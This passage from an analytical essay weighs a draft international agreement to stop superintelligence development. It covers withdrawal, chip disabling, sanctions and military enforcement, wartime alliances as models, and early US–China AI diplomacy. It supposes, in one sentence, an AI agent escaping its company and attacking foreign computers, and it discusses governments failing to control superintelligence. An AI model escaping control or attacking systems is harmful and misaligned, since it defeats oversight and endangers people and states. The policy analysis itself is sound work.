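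A country could also leave the agreement. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite the threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that are not in the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

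If sanctions fail, members may as a last resort hack, seize or bomb a project, and the others promise not to treat this as aggression. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but an agreement would remove one of that plan's main problems, which is that governments have to guess which improvement in AI justifies an attack. Under an agreement, they would set a numerical limit in advance and inspectors would check it. Governments would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power that exceeded the limit.

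Destroying the world's AI chips would make breakout much slower. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against destroying the chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they trust inspectors to notice cheating in time. Keeping the chips leaves their agreement more exposed to Aschenbrenner's objection.

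The draft agreement makes breakout harder than Aschenbrenner assumes, but only if governments adopt it early. If AI can do most of the research by then and a lead of a few months is decisive, a hidden project with a few thousand chips might succeed before anyone could confirm it existed.

### Whether fear could unite rivals

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. Aschenbrenner expects that greater worry would not help, because it would bring greater ambition. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers that rivals have often worked together against a common enemy they feared more than they feared each other. Churchill had spent decades opposing communism but supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

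These cases show that deep distrust does not rule out cooperation. They are less useful as evidence about timing, because Germany and Japan were already invading their neighbours when these alliances formed, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and less obviously external. It also says governments must act before a dangerous superintelligence exists, because afterwards it would be too late.

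The alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists was also a poor model of trust. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in 1941 while both sides were still officially fighting Japan, and the civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. Each side had kept preparing for the next conflict. If the United States and China cooperated in the same way, each would use the pause to prepare for the race that might follow.

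Their alliances were also against an enemy whose victory would have gained them nothing. By contrast, a government can hope that superintelligence will destroy its rivals' power and leave its own intact. MIRI expects some powerful people to go on believing this, and thinks the rest would have to stop them, by force if necessary. Fear would unite the two governments only if both thought they were unlikely to control what they built, which again means a high value of q.

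An agreement between these two countries would also not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would have to use that time to bring in other countries or cut off their supply of chips, which would be much easier if they worked together.

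### What the two governments have agreed so far

Scher and colleagues describe a series of steps towards the agreement, since they do not expect governments to accept all of it at once. The first steps are joint declarations and a promise not to begin AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two governments would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later.

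The United States and China have taken a few of the early steps. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI.

None of this limits what either country may build. The two countries gave up little by making the statement about nuclear weapons, because neither military wanted to let a machine decide whether to use them. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping its word. A safety channel could be more useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war.

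China has shown more interest than the United States in international rules on AI, but mostly in rules that would not limit training. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. The plan emphasised open access, common standards, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations. It also supported safety testing, but did not propose limiting or halting training. Xi promoted the organisation at a summit in South Korea that autumn, and China has offered to host it in Shanghai.

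These proposals suit a country that is behind, because open access would help Chinese companies get around American export controls and a United Nations process would give China more influence than a club of American allies would. The proposals do not show that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres, but American negotiators could test them, for example by asking whether the new organisation could collect reports of large training runs.

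The US government has been openly hostile to the idea. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and that September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. The dialogue announced a year later is a real but small change, since the administration still opposes slowing down.

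The next step on Scher and colleagues' list would reveal much more. Each country would tell the other where its largest data centres were and give notice of its largest training runs, but neither would have to stop anything. Most of these sites are already visible by satellite, so the disclosures would give away few secrets. Each government could then check the other's disclosures against its own intelligence and learn whether the other was willing to tell the truth about AI, which it would need to know before accepting any limit.
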